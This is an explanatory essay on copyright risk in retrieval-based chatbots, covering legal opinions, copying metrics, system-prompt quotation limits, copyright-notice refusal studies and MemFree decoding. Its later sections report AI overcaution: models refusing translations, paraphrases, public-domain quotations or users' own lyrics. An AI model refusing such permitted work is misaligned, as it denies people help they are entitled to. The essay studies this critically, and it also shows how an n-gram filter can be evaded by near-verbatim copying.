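*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes the case as one about the routine use of chatbots to get information, including news, and notes publishers' fear that summaries will replace their articles. It rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. It also rejects the idea that paraphrasing automatically takes an answer outside the publisher's rights. But Szpunar doubted that Like Company's own example would be covered by those rights, as Rijo reports. The details Gemini invented made the summary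 worse, but also less similar to the article.

Perplexity's argument about automation would be hard to sustain under this opinion. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken adequate measures to counter such use credibly and effectively.

Scholars disagree about how far the Court should go. Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argue that paraphrased summaries fall outside the press right if they stay within the exclusion for very short extracts. Google funded their study. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, call the publisher's complaint plausible but urge the Court to be cautious, because they think the case is poorly suited to setting general rules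 about AI.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes the opinion's economics instead. Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, and Schrepel says no competition authority has found this to be true. This criticism matters most to publishers, because a right to refuse is of little use to a website that cannot do without Google's traffic. The British opt-out rules are meant to address this problem.

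### What would remain if a system never copied verbatim

Preventing answers from sharing more than a few consecutive words with a retrieved passage would remove the plainest evidence in the Cohere case, the answers that reproduced whole paragraphs. It would not necessarily resolve claims over close paraphrase. The Second Circuit had already found in the Comline case that reworded news abstracts can infringe, and Szpunar's test depends on whether the expression is recognizable, which it can be even after every third word has changed. A limit on consecutive matching words does not detect this kind of copying, but some of the measures in the next section try to.

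The limit also would not affect copies the system makes before it writes anything. It would still fetch the *Herald* story, perhaps store it in an index, and put it in the prompt. A publisher could sue over those copies even if the reader saw only a single date. Whether they are lawful depends on fair use in the United States, and in the EU partly on whether the system had lawful access. An operator that gets past the *Herald*'s paywall would still have this problem even if the answer paraphrased the story well.

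Rewording may even add to the trademark risk. If the free paraphrase of the ferry story credited its mistaken cost overrun to the *Herald*, it would name the newspaper as the source of an error the newspaper never made. The Cohere claim involved entire invented articles, and a court might well treat one wrong figure in a linked summary differently. Still, a developer who forces a model to avoid the source's wording has reason to recheck the facts before attaching the source's name.

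Limits on copying could still help a developer in court. The publishers criticized Cohere for lacking guardrails, and under Szpunar's approach a provider's liability can depend on the measures it has taken. To be persuasive, though, those measures would have to work on ordinary questions and catch more than exact matches.

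## How copying from sources is measured

Developers need a way to measure copying to show that a safeguard against it works. Researchers have devised more than a dozen measures, most of which score an answer by comparing it with a source text. The score depends on what counts as a match, how long a match has to be, and whether the formula divides by the length of the answer or of the source. These choices can change which of two answers appears to copy more.

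### Counting shared runs

The simplest measure is the longest common run, the longest unbroken string of words or characters that appears in both answer A and source S:

longest run = max { |s| : s is an unbroken part of both A and S }

For the copied ferry answer this is 29 words, and for the close paraphrase it is five. The measure ignores every match except the longest, so an answer stitched together from ten separate eight-word runs scores only 8. Accumulated common runs correct this by adding up every shared run of at least k words:

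accumulated runs = Σ |s|, over all shared runs s with |s| ≥ k

The stitched answer now scores 80. The minimum length k excludes accidental matches, but it also excludes copied runs shorter than k. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026), a paper on suppressing memorized text, sets k to six words, and at that setting the close paraphrase scores zero.

Papers use the names of these measures loosely. Wei and colleagues call them the longest and accumulated common "subsequences", while He and colleagues call them common "substrings". A substring is unbroken, whereas a subsequence keeps the order of the words but may skip some. The difference is large for the first sentence of the close paraphrase, "Engineers took it off the route in March after discovering cracks in both propeller shafts". That sentence and the *Herald*'s each have 15 words. Their longest common substring has five words,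 but their longest common subsequence has 12, because only three words differ. Wei and colleagues probably mean unbroken runs, since they use the longest common subsequence to measure exact matches. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check the code.

### ROUGE-L, MinHash and embeddings

ROUGE-L, a score that researchers also use to grade summaries, counts subsequences on purpose. *Measuring Copyright Risks of Large Language Model via Partial Information Probing* (2024) gives the formulas. If L is the length of the longest common subsequence, m the length of the source and n the length of the answer, then

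recall = L / m

precision = L / n

F = (1 + β²) · recall · precision / (recall + β² · precision)

where a larger β gives recall more weight. The ferry sentence scores 12/15 = 0.80 on all three, since both texts have the same length. Whether that counts as copying depends on the cut-off. He and colleagues set theirs at 0.4, while a 2024 benchmark discussed below counts only scores above 0.8, which the sentence just misses.

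ROUGE-L works best on texts of similar length, and a RAG answer is usually much shorter than its source. The copied ferry answer has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.49, because it reproduces 29 of the passage's 59 words. If the passage were part of a 1,000-word article, recall would fall to about 0.03 for the same answer. Precision tends to rise with source length, because a longer source will contain more of an answer's ordinary words in the right order by chance.

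MinHash is a cheap way to compare many texts. A program breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words (three, in He and colleagues' version), and estimates

J = (shingles in both texts) / (distinct shingles in either text)

To save space, it stores a short list of hash values for each text instead of all the shingles. The two ferry sentences have 13 shingles each and share six, so J is 6/20, or 0.30. Replacing three of the 15 words removed more than half the matches. J also falls when a short answer copies from a long source. Wei and colleagues add Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. This distance rises if an answer copies two sentences but reverses their order, even though it copies just as much text.

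None of these scores can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with its source. Embedding similarity can, at least in principle. A model turns each text into a vector, as in retrieval, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A good answer about the ferry should mean much the same as the passage, so a high score can't show whether the answer borrowed the passage's wording or only reported its facts correctly. The score also wouldn't reliably reveal the free paraphrase's mistake about the cost, because that sentence is still about the same ferry, shafts and £3.4 million.

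### Copy coverage and copy density

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, wanted to know how much editors copy when they summarize their own publications' articles, and collected 1.3 million summaries to find out. Their program reads a summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run starting there that also appears in the article, marks that run as a fragment, and continues after it. If the word appears nowhere in the article, the program moves on to the next one. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, apply the same procedure to RAG answers. With |A| for the length of the answer and |f| for the length of each fragment,

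copy coverage = (1 / |A|) · Σ |f|

copy density = (1 / |A|) · Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the answer's words that are in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, counting a word outside any fragment as zero. Grusky and colleagues added density because a writer can take many single words from an article and rearrange them into statements that aren't in the article.

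A fragment can be as short as one word, so "the" and "of" nearly always count as copied, and almost any answer with a long source has high coverage. *Multi-LexSum* (2022), a collection of summaries of civil rights lawsuits, has a coverage of 0.94 but a density of only 2 to 4. The *Newsroom* summaries have a lower coverage, 0.83, but a density of 9.5, so their copied stretches are much longer. Long and colleagues prompted a small Llama model to answer strictly from its passages, and the median answer had a coverage of 0.55 and a density of 2.7.

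Both scores also depend on the answer's length. The density of a fully copied answer equals its word count, so the copied ferry answer scores 29 and a copied answer twice as long would score 58. Coverage is distorted for very short answers, because a correct four-word answer can hardly avoid using the passage's words. One method that Long and colleagues tested gave answers with a median length of four tokens and a median coverage of 1.0.

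### A sentence test and a character limit

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) classifies each sentence as copied or authored, so that models can be trained only on what they wrote themselves. Ignoring capitalization, it counts a word as copied if it falls within a run of at least five consecutive words that also appears in the passages. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words are copied, and authored otherwise.

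Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, look at whole responses. Given N responses and a collection C of protected texts, their measure is

%R>Q(τ) = (1 / N) · (number of responses containing a run of more than τ characters from C)

expressed as a percentage. They set τ at 50 or 100 characters. Most of the other scores compare an answer with one reference text, but this one finds quotes from anywhere in the collection. Searching a large collection for every possible run would be slow, so they use a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a match that isn't there but never misses a real one. They kept the rate of false alarms below 0.1%.

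Two more invented sentences about the ferry show how the measures can give different results. Each has 20 words, of which 14 come from the *Herald* passage and six do not appear in it.

> Staff **pulled it from the route in March after finding cracks**, while subsequent **repairs cost £3.4 million**, its owners revealed.

> Crews withdrew her **after finding cracks in both propeller shafts**; owners **said repairs cost £3.4 million, about twice** initial projections.

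| Measure | Fragments of 10 and 4 words | Fragments of 7 and 7 words |
|---|---|---|
| Copy coverage | 14/20 = 0.70 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Copy density | (100 + 16)/20 = 5.8 | (49 + 49)/20 = 4.9 |
| Longest common run | 10 words, 54 characters | 7 words, 45 characters |
| Accumulated runs of six words or more | 10 | 14 |
| Share of words in runs of five or more | 10/20 = 0.50 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Sentence test | Copied, at exactly the cut-off | Copied |
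| 50-character limit | Over | Under |

Both sentences have the same coverage. The "Staff" sentence scores worse on density and longest run, but the "Crews" sentence scores worse on accumulated runs and five-word share. If its long fragment were one word shorter, the "Staff" sentence would fall to 0.45 and count as authored, even though it would still copy nine consecutive words from the *Herald*. The "Crews" sentence stays within the 50-character limit although it takes more of the *Herald*'s account in substantial runs. A system that enforced only that limit could fill an answer with copied seven-word fragments.

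Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a close paraphrase can count as authored, because their test only matches words. In the close paraphrase of the ferry story, the first sentence fails the test and the second passes. The first has two shared runs of exactly five words, so 10 of its 15 words count as copied. The second follows the *Herald* just as closely but counts as authored because it has no shared run longer than four words. To look for near-verbatim copying among authored sentences, the researchers also used ROUGE-L to compare each one with the most similar sentence in the passages.

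### Averages and worst cases

Averaging copying scores can hide the answers most likely to cause a lawsuit. If 990 of 1,000 answers copy nothing and ten reproduce a 300-word article in full, the average is three copied words per answer, the same as if every answer had copied only three words, such as the names of a ferry and its operator.

Wei and colleagues report a win rate, the probability that a method scores better than another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen measure and test example. This combines eight measures into one figure, but the figure depends on which methods are compared and doesn't measure how much text was copied. Zhang and colleagues add the longest match over all test examples to show the worst case. A method's win rate can improve while its longest match gets worse. In one of their tests on news articles, a standing instruction not to copy raised the win rate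 from 26.7% to 33.3%, while the longest match grew from 314 characters to 575.

A maximum tends to rise with the number of examples, so a developer who tests 100 questions will usually report a lower maximum than one who tests 10,000 on the same system. %R>Q(τ) is easier to compare because it is a rate, but a result of zero is easy to misread. If none of 1,000 independent responses contains a long quote, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 answers with long quotes in every million.

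### Why memorization tests don't transfer

Memorization tests use many of the same formulas, but they measure whether a text is stored in a model's weights. The usual test is extraction from a prefix, in which researchers give the model the opening of a text from its training data and check whether it continues the text correctly. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces models built for studying memorization, uses the first 50 tokens of a passage as the prompt and compares the next 100 with the original by exact match and ROUGE-L. *RECAP* (2025) counts a 40-token passage as memorized even if up to five tokens differ, to allow for things like punctuation. Lowering that tolerance reduced the count for every model, but all of them still reproduced hundreds of passages exactly.

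A single attempt can miss text that the model would produce on the tenth. Probabilistic extraction avoids this by calculating the chance that the model would produce the whole continuation y in one random attempt after the prefix x:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Based on the Copyright Office's figures, Llama 3 would complete Chomsky's nonsense sentence from its first word with a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 15%. It should therefore produce the full sentence at least once in about seven attempts, on average. A test that accepted only the model's most likely next word might miss the sentence.

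These tests rely on the text being absent from the prompt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example of asking a chatbot to repeat the first line of *Harry Potter*. A chatbot that does so shows only that it can follow instructions. A RAG system always puts the source in the prompt, so a high probability for the next word of the *Herald* story does not show whether the story is stored in the weights. Cooper and colleagues' summary score has the same limitation. It measures how far a method closes the gap between a "risky" model, trained partly on copyrighted text, and a "safe" one, trained only on openly licensed text. If both had the *Herald* story in their prompts, the safe model could copy it too.

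The length thresholds don't suit RAG either. According to Cooper, the standard minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. A RAG operator already knows which passages the model saw, so they can be fairly confident that a distinctive eight-word match was copied. The 37-word minimum would miss the copied ferry answer.

Cooper mainly criticizes a paper called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training. Its measure pooled every match of five or more words from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts included detailed plot summaries made from the excerpts themselves, so a model could have rebuilt some phrases from words in the prompt. The paper removed matches that repeated five consecutive words from the prompt, but Cooper argues that this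 misses phrases that rearrange the prompt's words. Cooper also points out that for 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no run of more than 20 words matched the target excerpt. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are real extraction.

The five-word minimum is easier to defend in Pham and colleagues' sentence test, which is not meant to prove that the text came from the model's weights. Chance matches still inflate the score. Cooper's remedy in memorization research is a negative control that repeats the whole procedure on books published after the model's training. A RAG developer could similarly score each answer against a comparable article that the system did not retrieve. Its overlap with that article is roughly what two writers on the same subject would share anyway.

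*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes a control for the extreme case in which the output is a word-for-word copy of the retrieved text. After building a question-answering system over a curated collection, the developers asked what score such a copy would have earned on the same questions. If a test only checks whether the answer contains the right name, a copy does as well as a reasoned reply, because the name is already in the prompt. Such a test can't show whether a limit on copying has reduced the system's ability to reason.

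Prefix tests also differ from what users do. Even in their RAG experiments, Wei and colleagues gave the model an article's opening words and asked it to continue. This shows how readily a model copies when prompted to continue a text, but few people look up news by typing the start of an article. The difference between tests and ordinary use also came up in the Cohere case, over the investigators' samples.

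### Plots, characters and style

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure copying from memorized fiction, including copying that leaves few shared words. To test literal copying, they give a model 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted novels and compare its continuation with the next 50 words of the novel. They report the share of cases with a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 rather than the average score, because most scores were low and a few were very high.

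To test for non-literal copying, researchers have the model write an "original" story from an opening based on one event in a novel. A smaller model then checks how many of 20 important events from the book appear in the story, using a list GPT-4 had made from a study guide's summary. A separate program looks for the names of the novel's characters. The thresholds are five events and three characters.

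GPT-4-Turbo copied literally less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.4% of cases against 2.0%) but passed the threshold for event copying more often (3.4% against 1.5%). Human annotators who checked the method agreed closely with it on character names but less on events, where about a third of the matches it found were false.

CopyBench's method for detecting non-literal copying would not work for news, where the events are facts. A correct free paraphrase that reported every event in the *Herald* story would get the worst possible score.

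Later work has often returned to measuring shared words. He et al. reuse CopyBench's 16 novels but apply six measures of overlapping text and none of plot or character. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) moves further away from word overlap. With EU copyright law in mind, it uses language models to judge whether an answer has taken over a source's style. It reports up to ten such scores for each pair of texts, alongside exact match, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4, a translation score based on shared runs of up to four words. Style scores might eventually help identify the recognizable expression in Advocate General Szpunar's test, but unlike word counts, they first require evidence that the judging model can recognize style.

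### Quotations, names and stock phrases

All measures based on shared words treat a marked quotation like unmarked copying. The second sentence of the quoted ferry answer has 14 words, eight of them in quotation marks and credited to the operator. The sentence test counts it as copied, with a share of 0.57. A system that quotes honestly could therefore score worse than one that removes the quotation marks and changes every fifth word. Developers can avoid this by checking each marked quotation against its source, removing exact matches before scoring, and reporting their number and length separately. These figures matter because an answer made up entirely of correct quotations may still serve as a substitute for the article.

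Names and fixed phrases also raise scores. "United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization" has more than 60 characters, so an answer that uses the full name exceeds a 50-character limit. Zhang and colleagues recognize that a name can exceed the limit and still be reasonable to quote. The stock news phrase "did not respond to a request for comment" has only 40 characters, but its eight words are enough for the sentence test to count all of them. Legal and medical texts have many such phrases, and rewording them to lower the score may change their meaning.

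The definition of a word can affect the result. Cooper notes that the code behind *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* splits "don't" in two, so some five-word matches contain fewer than five readable words. If software split "£3.4" at the decimal point, "repairs cost £3.4 million" would count as five words, and the "Staff" sentence's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.71.

### Why no score settles infringement

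Wei and colleagues describe their measures as indicators of risk that do not settle whether an output infringes. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from theirs. One reason is that the formulas give every word the same weight, whether or not it belongs to the original expression that copyright protects.

Most of these scores also use a different denominator from the courts. In the Meltwater case, Judge Cote asked what share of each article the extracts had taken. Copy coverage gives the share of the answer that came from the source, so a one-sentence answer copied from a 300-page book scores 1.0. ROUGE-L recall is closer to Cote's calculation, but like the other scores it is calculated on one answer at a time, so it would miss the accumulation of short extracts that worried the European court in Infopaq.

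The scores also don't measure whether readers still need the original. Cooper treats market substitution as separate from anything a memorization test can find, and the same is true of tests for copying from retrieved passages. To measure it, an operator would need data on what readers did next, such as the click-through rates in the Meltwater case.

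## Limiting quotation by instruction

The easiest way to limit copying is to tell the model how much it may quote. Developers usually do this in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. This takes no training or new software, and the developer can change the instruction in minutes. However, the model may not follow it, or may apply it too broadly and refuse harmless requests.

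### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, included the rule "Respect creators and their rights", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The rule's examples were requests for a song's lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the two cases are quite different, since lyrics are usually freely available.

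In the version it published that October, OpenAI (2025) says that a model should carry out limited requests to translate, paraphrase or summarize text that users supply themselves, even if it would otherwise restrict the output, and should assume that the user has the right to provide the text. The passage is about restricted and sensitive material, not copyright in particular. It covers only what the user puts directly into the conversation, so it would not apply to a passage that a RAG system has fetched.

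The same document ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules take priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. Text returned by a tool, such as a web search, has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives it some. Under this ranking, a model could treat "All rights reserved" on a retrieved page as information about the page but would not have to obey it as an instruction.

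OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, includes web browser instructions with the line "Do not quote more than 10 words directly from the tool output" and a request for citations by line number. OpenAI trained the models with this browser and advises developers who want to offer browsing to put the same text in the system prompt.

Anthropic's rule is stricter but sets no numerical limit. The prompt dated 1 September in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". After declining a request, Claude must also decline reworded versions for the rest of the conversation, and it offers to describe or analyse the work instead. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, whatever the user says.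 Anthropic added the rule within days of news that two music publishers were suing it for training on lyrics. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

The rule varies between Claude models. The refusal instructions in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contain no such ban. Both prompts mention an "ip_reminder", presumably about intellectual property, which is one of several warnings that Anthropic may insert into a conversation when a program called a classifier flags certain kinds of content.

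Anthropic also seems to keep its web search instructions out of the published prompts. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its prompt, its reply described extra blocks of instructions, including search and citation guidelines, that depend on which features are on. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but if this account is right, any limit on quoting retrieved pages is in a part of the prompt that outsiders can't read.

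### Ten words from the *Herald*

The gpt-oss limit clearly rules out the copied ferry answer, which repeats 29 words in a row. It is less clear about the quoted answer. The two quotations there have seven and eight words, so each is short enough, but together they come to 15. A model that took ten words as the total for the whole answer might write this instead:

> Engineers withdrew the ferry in March because both propeller shafts had cracked. The operator put the repairs at £3.4 million, "about twice the first estimate", according to the *Tolsay Herald*.

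This version still answers both parts of the question, and the five quoted words preserve the comparison that the free paraphrase got wrong. Dropping the other quotation has two small drawbacks. The *Herald* reported that engineers pulled the ferry "after finding cracks", while this version presents the cracks as the cause, which is very likely true but was not in the article. Readers also can no longer find the words by searching the article.

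The limit also permits a good deal of copying. The close paraphrase passes without quotation marks because its shared runs are short. If the limit applies to each run separately, the "Staff" sentence from the section on measurement passes too, with exactly ten consecutive words from the *Herald*. A model that applies the limit only to text in quotation marks could copy a paragraph without them. Copied words could also add up over several questions, as the extracts could in Infopaq.

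Anthropic's rule has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it forbids even the five quoted words, since they are part of a passage from an article. Anthropic probably meant the rule for people who ask for the text itself, but the wording does not limit it to them.

### Tests with copyright notices

If models recognized copyright notices, publishers could limit copying without relying on the developer's prompt. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts containing extracts of 100, 500 or 1,000 words from 40 books, film scripts, news articles and pieces of software documentation. Each extract appeared with its original notice, with a plain "All rights reserved", or with no notice. The researchers asked the models to repeat the text, extract a sentence from it, paraphrase it or translate it, and worded these requests in many ways, for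 a total of 43,200 prompts.

The test covered six models, and GPT-4 judged which responses were refusals. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 98% of a sample of 200. GPT-4 Turbo refused 53% of requests to repeat the text, 19% to translate it, 5% to extract from it, and none to paraphrase it. Llama 3 70B refused 22% of the requests to repeat, and the other four models refused between 0% and 11%. Five of the six models behaved almost identically whatever the notice. GPT-4 Turbo copied less when there was a notice, and slightly less again when the notice was the original.

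The paper opens with an example where a model refuses a direct request for copyrighted text but complies when the text is already in its prompt. The experiments did not test this difference, because they always supplied the text. The difference is still plausible, since a request for a chapter of a named novel is easy to recognize as a copyright problem, while "echo the earlier paragraph" looks like routine text editing. Xu, Li and colleagues suspect that developers had trained models more against plain repetition than against paraphrase or translation.

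A perfect refusal rate would not have been a good result, however. One of the study's examples of a violation is a model extracting a sentence of only five words, "Tea braced between her knees". One of the software documents had a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse on certain conditions.

The researchers also tried adding the word "copyrighted" to their requests to GPT-4 Turbo, or putting a warning in front of them: "Don't follow the instructions if the input contains copyrighted content!!!" The warning reduced copying more than the extra word, and repeating it ten times helped a little more. With both measures combined, the average word overlap with the original fell below 40%, but the model still reproduced a lot of text.

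### Notices in pictures

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, repeated the exercise in December 2025 with models that can read images. They showed 12 models pictures of text from 250 books, news articles, songs and software documents, and made the same four kinds of request, using 50,000 prompts. Some prompts had no copyright notice, and others had a general or specific one, either inside the picture or as text beside it. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for five of the models. The last column is the average refusal rate when the work's own notice appeared as text.

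| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average | Average with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 53 | 8 | 95 | 62 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Differences between developers were much larger than the effect of a notice. The notice clearly affected Claude 3.7, but the nine models that were not Claude or from OpenAI never changed their average refusal rate by as much as five percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 responded more to notices in text than in the picture. Even GPT-4o, the most cautious model, nearly always agreed to paraphrase.

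The similarity scores are harder to interpret. When asked to repeat a text, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an average ROUGE-L score of 94 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 39, which fits their refusal rates. But Gemini 2.0 scored only 49 while refusing almost nothing. It may have misread some of the pictures or reproduced only part of the text, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model was avoiding verbatim reproduction.

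Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures may not apply to the ones in use in late 2026. Willison tried one of the copyright examples in Fable 5.1's prompt, a request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, as in the example. This was a single trial, and the prompt already contained the answer, so it gives little indication of how the model would treat a news article.

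### Why models don't follow the limits

An instruction not to copy often conflicts with the user's request. In the 2024 test, the two were in the same message and contradicted each other. A limit in the system prompt should work better, because developers train models to rank it above the user's wishes, though OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The retrieved passage also makes the instruction harder to follow, because copying easily continues once it has begun. Zhang and colleagues found long matches even with a standing instruction not to copy.

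A word limit also requires the model to count words, which is difficult because it writes tokens. To obey a ten-word limit, it has to detect that its last few words match a passage and keep count of them, perhaps across several paragraphs and sources. Willison (2025) quoted a Claude system prompt that told the model to number each word when asked for a count, which suggests that its counts were otherwise unreliable. A model that reasons before it answers could draft the answer and number the quoted words, but this takes extra time and computation.

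In its documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that describing an output format in the prompt influences the model but does not guarantee that it will comply. It therefore tells developers to enforce the format while the model is generating text. A filter could enforce a limit on quotation in the same way.

The model also usually can't identify the text's owner. Nothing in the *Herald* story would show whether the system's operator has a licence, or whether the person asking works for the newspaper. A copyright notice might help, but it often appears at the foot of a page, and a system that splits pages into passages may omit it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues add that models cannot trace where a text came from or determine whether its copyright has expired since their training.

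### Refusing text that people may use

A developer who doesn't know who owns a text risks either reproducing someone else's work or keeping owners from using their own. OpenAI tells its models to trust users about ownership. Anthropic has told Fable 5.1 not to, and its ban extends to lines that the user pastes in "one at a time and describes as their own song". This keeps users from evading the ban by claiming someone else's lyrics, but the model could also refuse to use a songwriter's own words when they want help with a chorus.

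The rule may also prevent quotation from works in the public domain. US copyright on works published in 1929 and 1930 had expired by 2026, so the cut-off is two years too early for American users. The exemption also mentions only lyrics and poems, so a model that followed it literally would refuse to quote a paragraph from a Jane Austen novel.

The problem could be more common for companies that use RAG on their own files. If the *Herald* gives its reporters a tool for searching its archive, where every story carries the newspaper's copyright notice, a model that responds to notices might refuse to quote those stories to the paper's own staff. The developer knows who owns the archive and can state this in the system prompt. A general-purpose assistant, however, has no ownership information about an article that a user pastes in. Even without a notice, GPT-4o refused 95% of requests to translate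 copyrighted text, presumably including some that people would make only to read a foreign article for themselves.

Training a model to be more careful may make this worse. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that models fine-tuned for copyright awareness tended to reject any material they encountered, but give no refusal rates. Their alternative, CopyGuard, looks for a copyright notice and, if there is none, searches the web for the source and its copyright status. It adds a reminder to the prompt only if the work is protected and the request looks like copying. CopyGuard raised GPT-4o-mini's average refusal rate from 22% to 66%.

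In a check for over-refusal, LLaVA-1.5 7B with CopyGuard refused none of 80 requests involving uncopyrighted text and none of 80 harmless requests, such as summaries, about copyrighted text. It refused none of them without CopyGuard either, and results are reported only for this one small model. CopyGuard raised the model's refusal rate for requests to paraphrase copyrighted text from 1% to 97%, because CopyGuard's instructions classify paraphrase as likely infringement. That is a poor fit for RAG, where good answers are often largely paraphrase. CopyGuard also checks whether a work is in copyright but not whether the user has permission to copy it, so the *Herald*'s reporters would get the same refusals as anyone else.

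## Blocking copied text while the answer is being generated

A quotation limit in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. A developer who runs the model can also enforce a limit in software by changing how the system picks each token. At every step, the model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding program then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability. The program can exclude or penalize particular tokens before it picks. This requires access to the logits, which companies that sell models as online services may not offer.

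Researchers designed most of these methods to keep models from reproducing memorized training text. They work less well, and sometimes not at all, when the text is in the prompt.

### MemFree

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, introduced MemFree, which keeps a model from producing any run of n tokens that appears in a blocklist. The procedure is:

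1. Break every text in the blocklist into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n tokens, and store them in an index.
2. At each step of the answer, take the model's most likely next token and join it to the n − 1 tokens before it.
3. If the index contains that n-gram, set the token's probability to zero and try the next most likely token.
4. Otherwise, add the token to the answer and go on to the next step.

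The program needs to look up only the n-gram that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones.

MemFree replaces only the tokens that would complete a listed run, so the model can continue with the rest of the answer. The alternative is to check finished answers and generate a new one whenever a check fails, but a model that strongly favours a copied text may never produce an answer that passes.

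In a RAG system, the blocklist could be the retrieved passages. A 1,000-word article has roughly 1,300 tokens and almost as many n-grams, so a lookup table can hold them all. A blocklist of millions of documents needs a more compact structure, such as the Bloom filter MemFree uses.

### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program runs it through k hash functions, each of which turns the item into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, the program computes the same k positions and reports a match if every bit there is 1. An item in the filter always matches, so the filter never misses one. An item that is not in the filter can also match, if other items happen to have set all of its bits. With N items stored, the chance of such a false alarm is about

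false-alarm rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, the fraction of bits that are still 0 is e^(−0.7), or 0.497, so about half are 1. The chance that seven positions all hold a 1 is then 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%.

A developer can also start from an acceptable false-alarm rate f and work out the size:

bits per item = −ln(f) / (ln 2)²

hash functions = (bits per item) · ln 2, rounded up

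For a rate of 1%, this gives 9.6 bits per item and 7 hash functions, the settings that Ippolito and colleagues used. They set n at 10 and built their filter from the Pile, a training corpus of about 800 gigabytes. Storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They kept only those that occurred at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text, and this cut the filter to 1.6 gigabytes. Checking 10,000 n-grams took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

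At a false-alarm rate of 0.8% per token, a 200-token answer that copies nothing will have 1.6 false alarms on average, and an 80% chance of at least one. Most do little harm, because the program only swaps one token for the next most likely. But if the token is part of a number, the swap can make the answer wrong.

MemFree prevented nearly all exact copying in a test on GPT-Neo, a model with 6 billion parameters. When prompted with extracts from its training data, the model reproduced more than 12,000 of them word for word without MemFree and four with it. Those four came from texts too rare to be in the filter.

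### What gets past the filter

To see what happens when the source is in the prompt, suppose that a system blocks every run of six words from the *Tolsay Herald* story, treats each word as a token and ignores punctuation. The model starts to copy the two sentences about the repairs. An answer might come out like this, with the replacements in bold:

> Engineers pulled it from the **schedule** in March after finding cracks **within** both propeller shafts. The operator, **Bray** Line, said repairs cost £3.4 **m**, about twice the first estimate.

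The program has rejected "route", "in", "Brae" and "million", each of which would have completed a run of six copied words. The other 25 of the 29 words still match the *Herald*'s, in the same order. A replaced word breaks every run that contains it, so the model can copy five more words before the next rejection. In general, a model can copy n − 1 of every n tokens without producing a listed n-gram.

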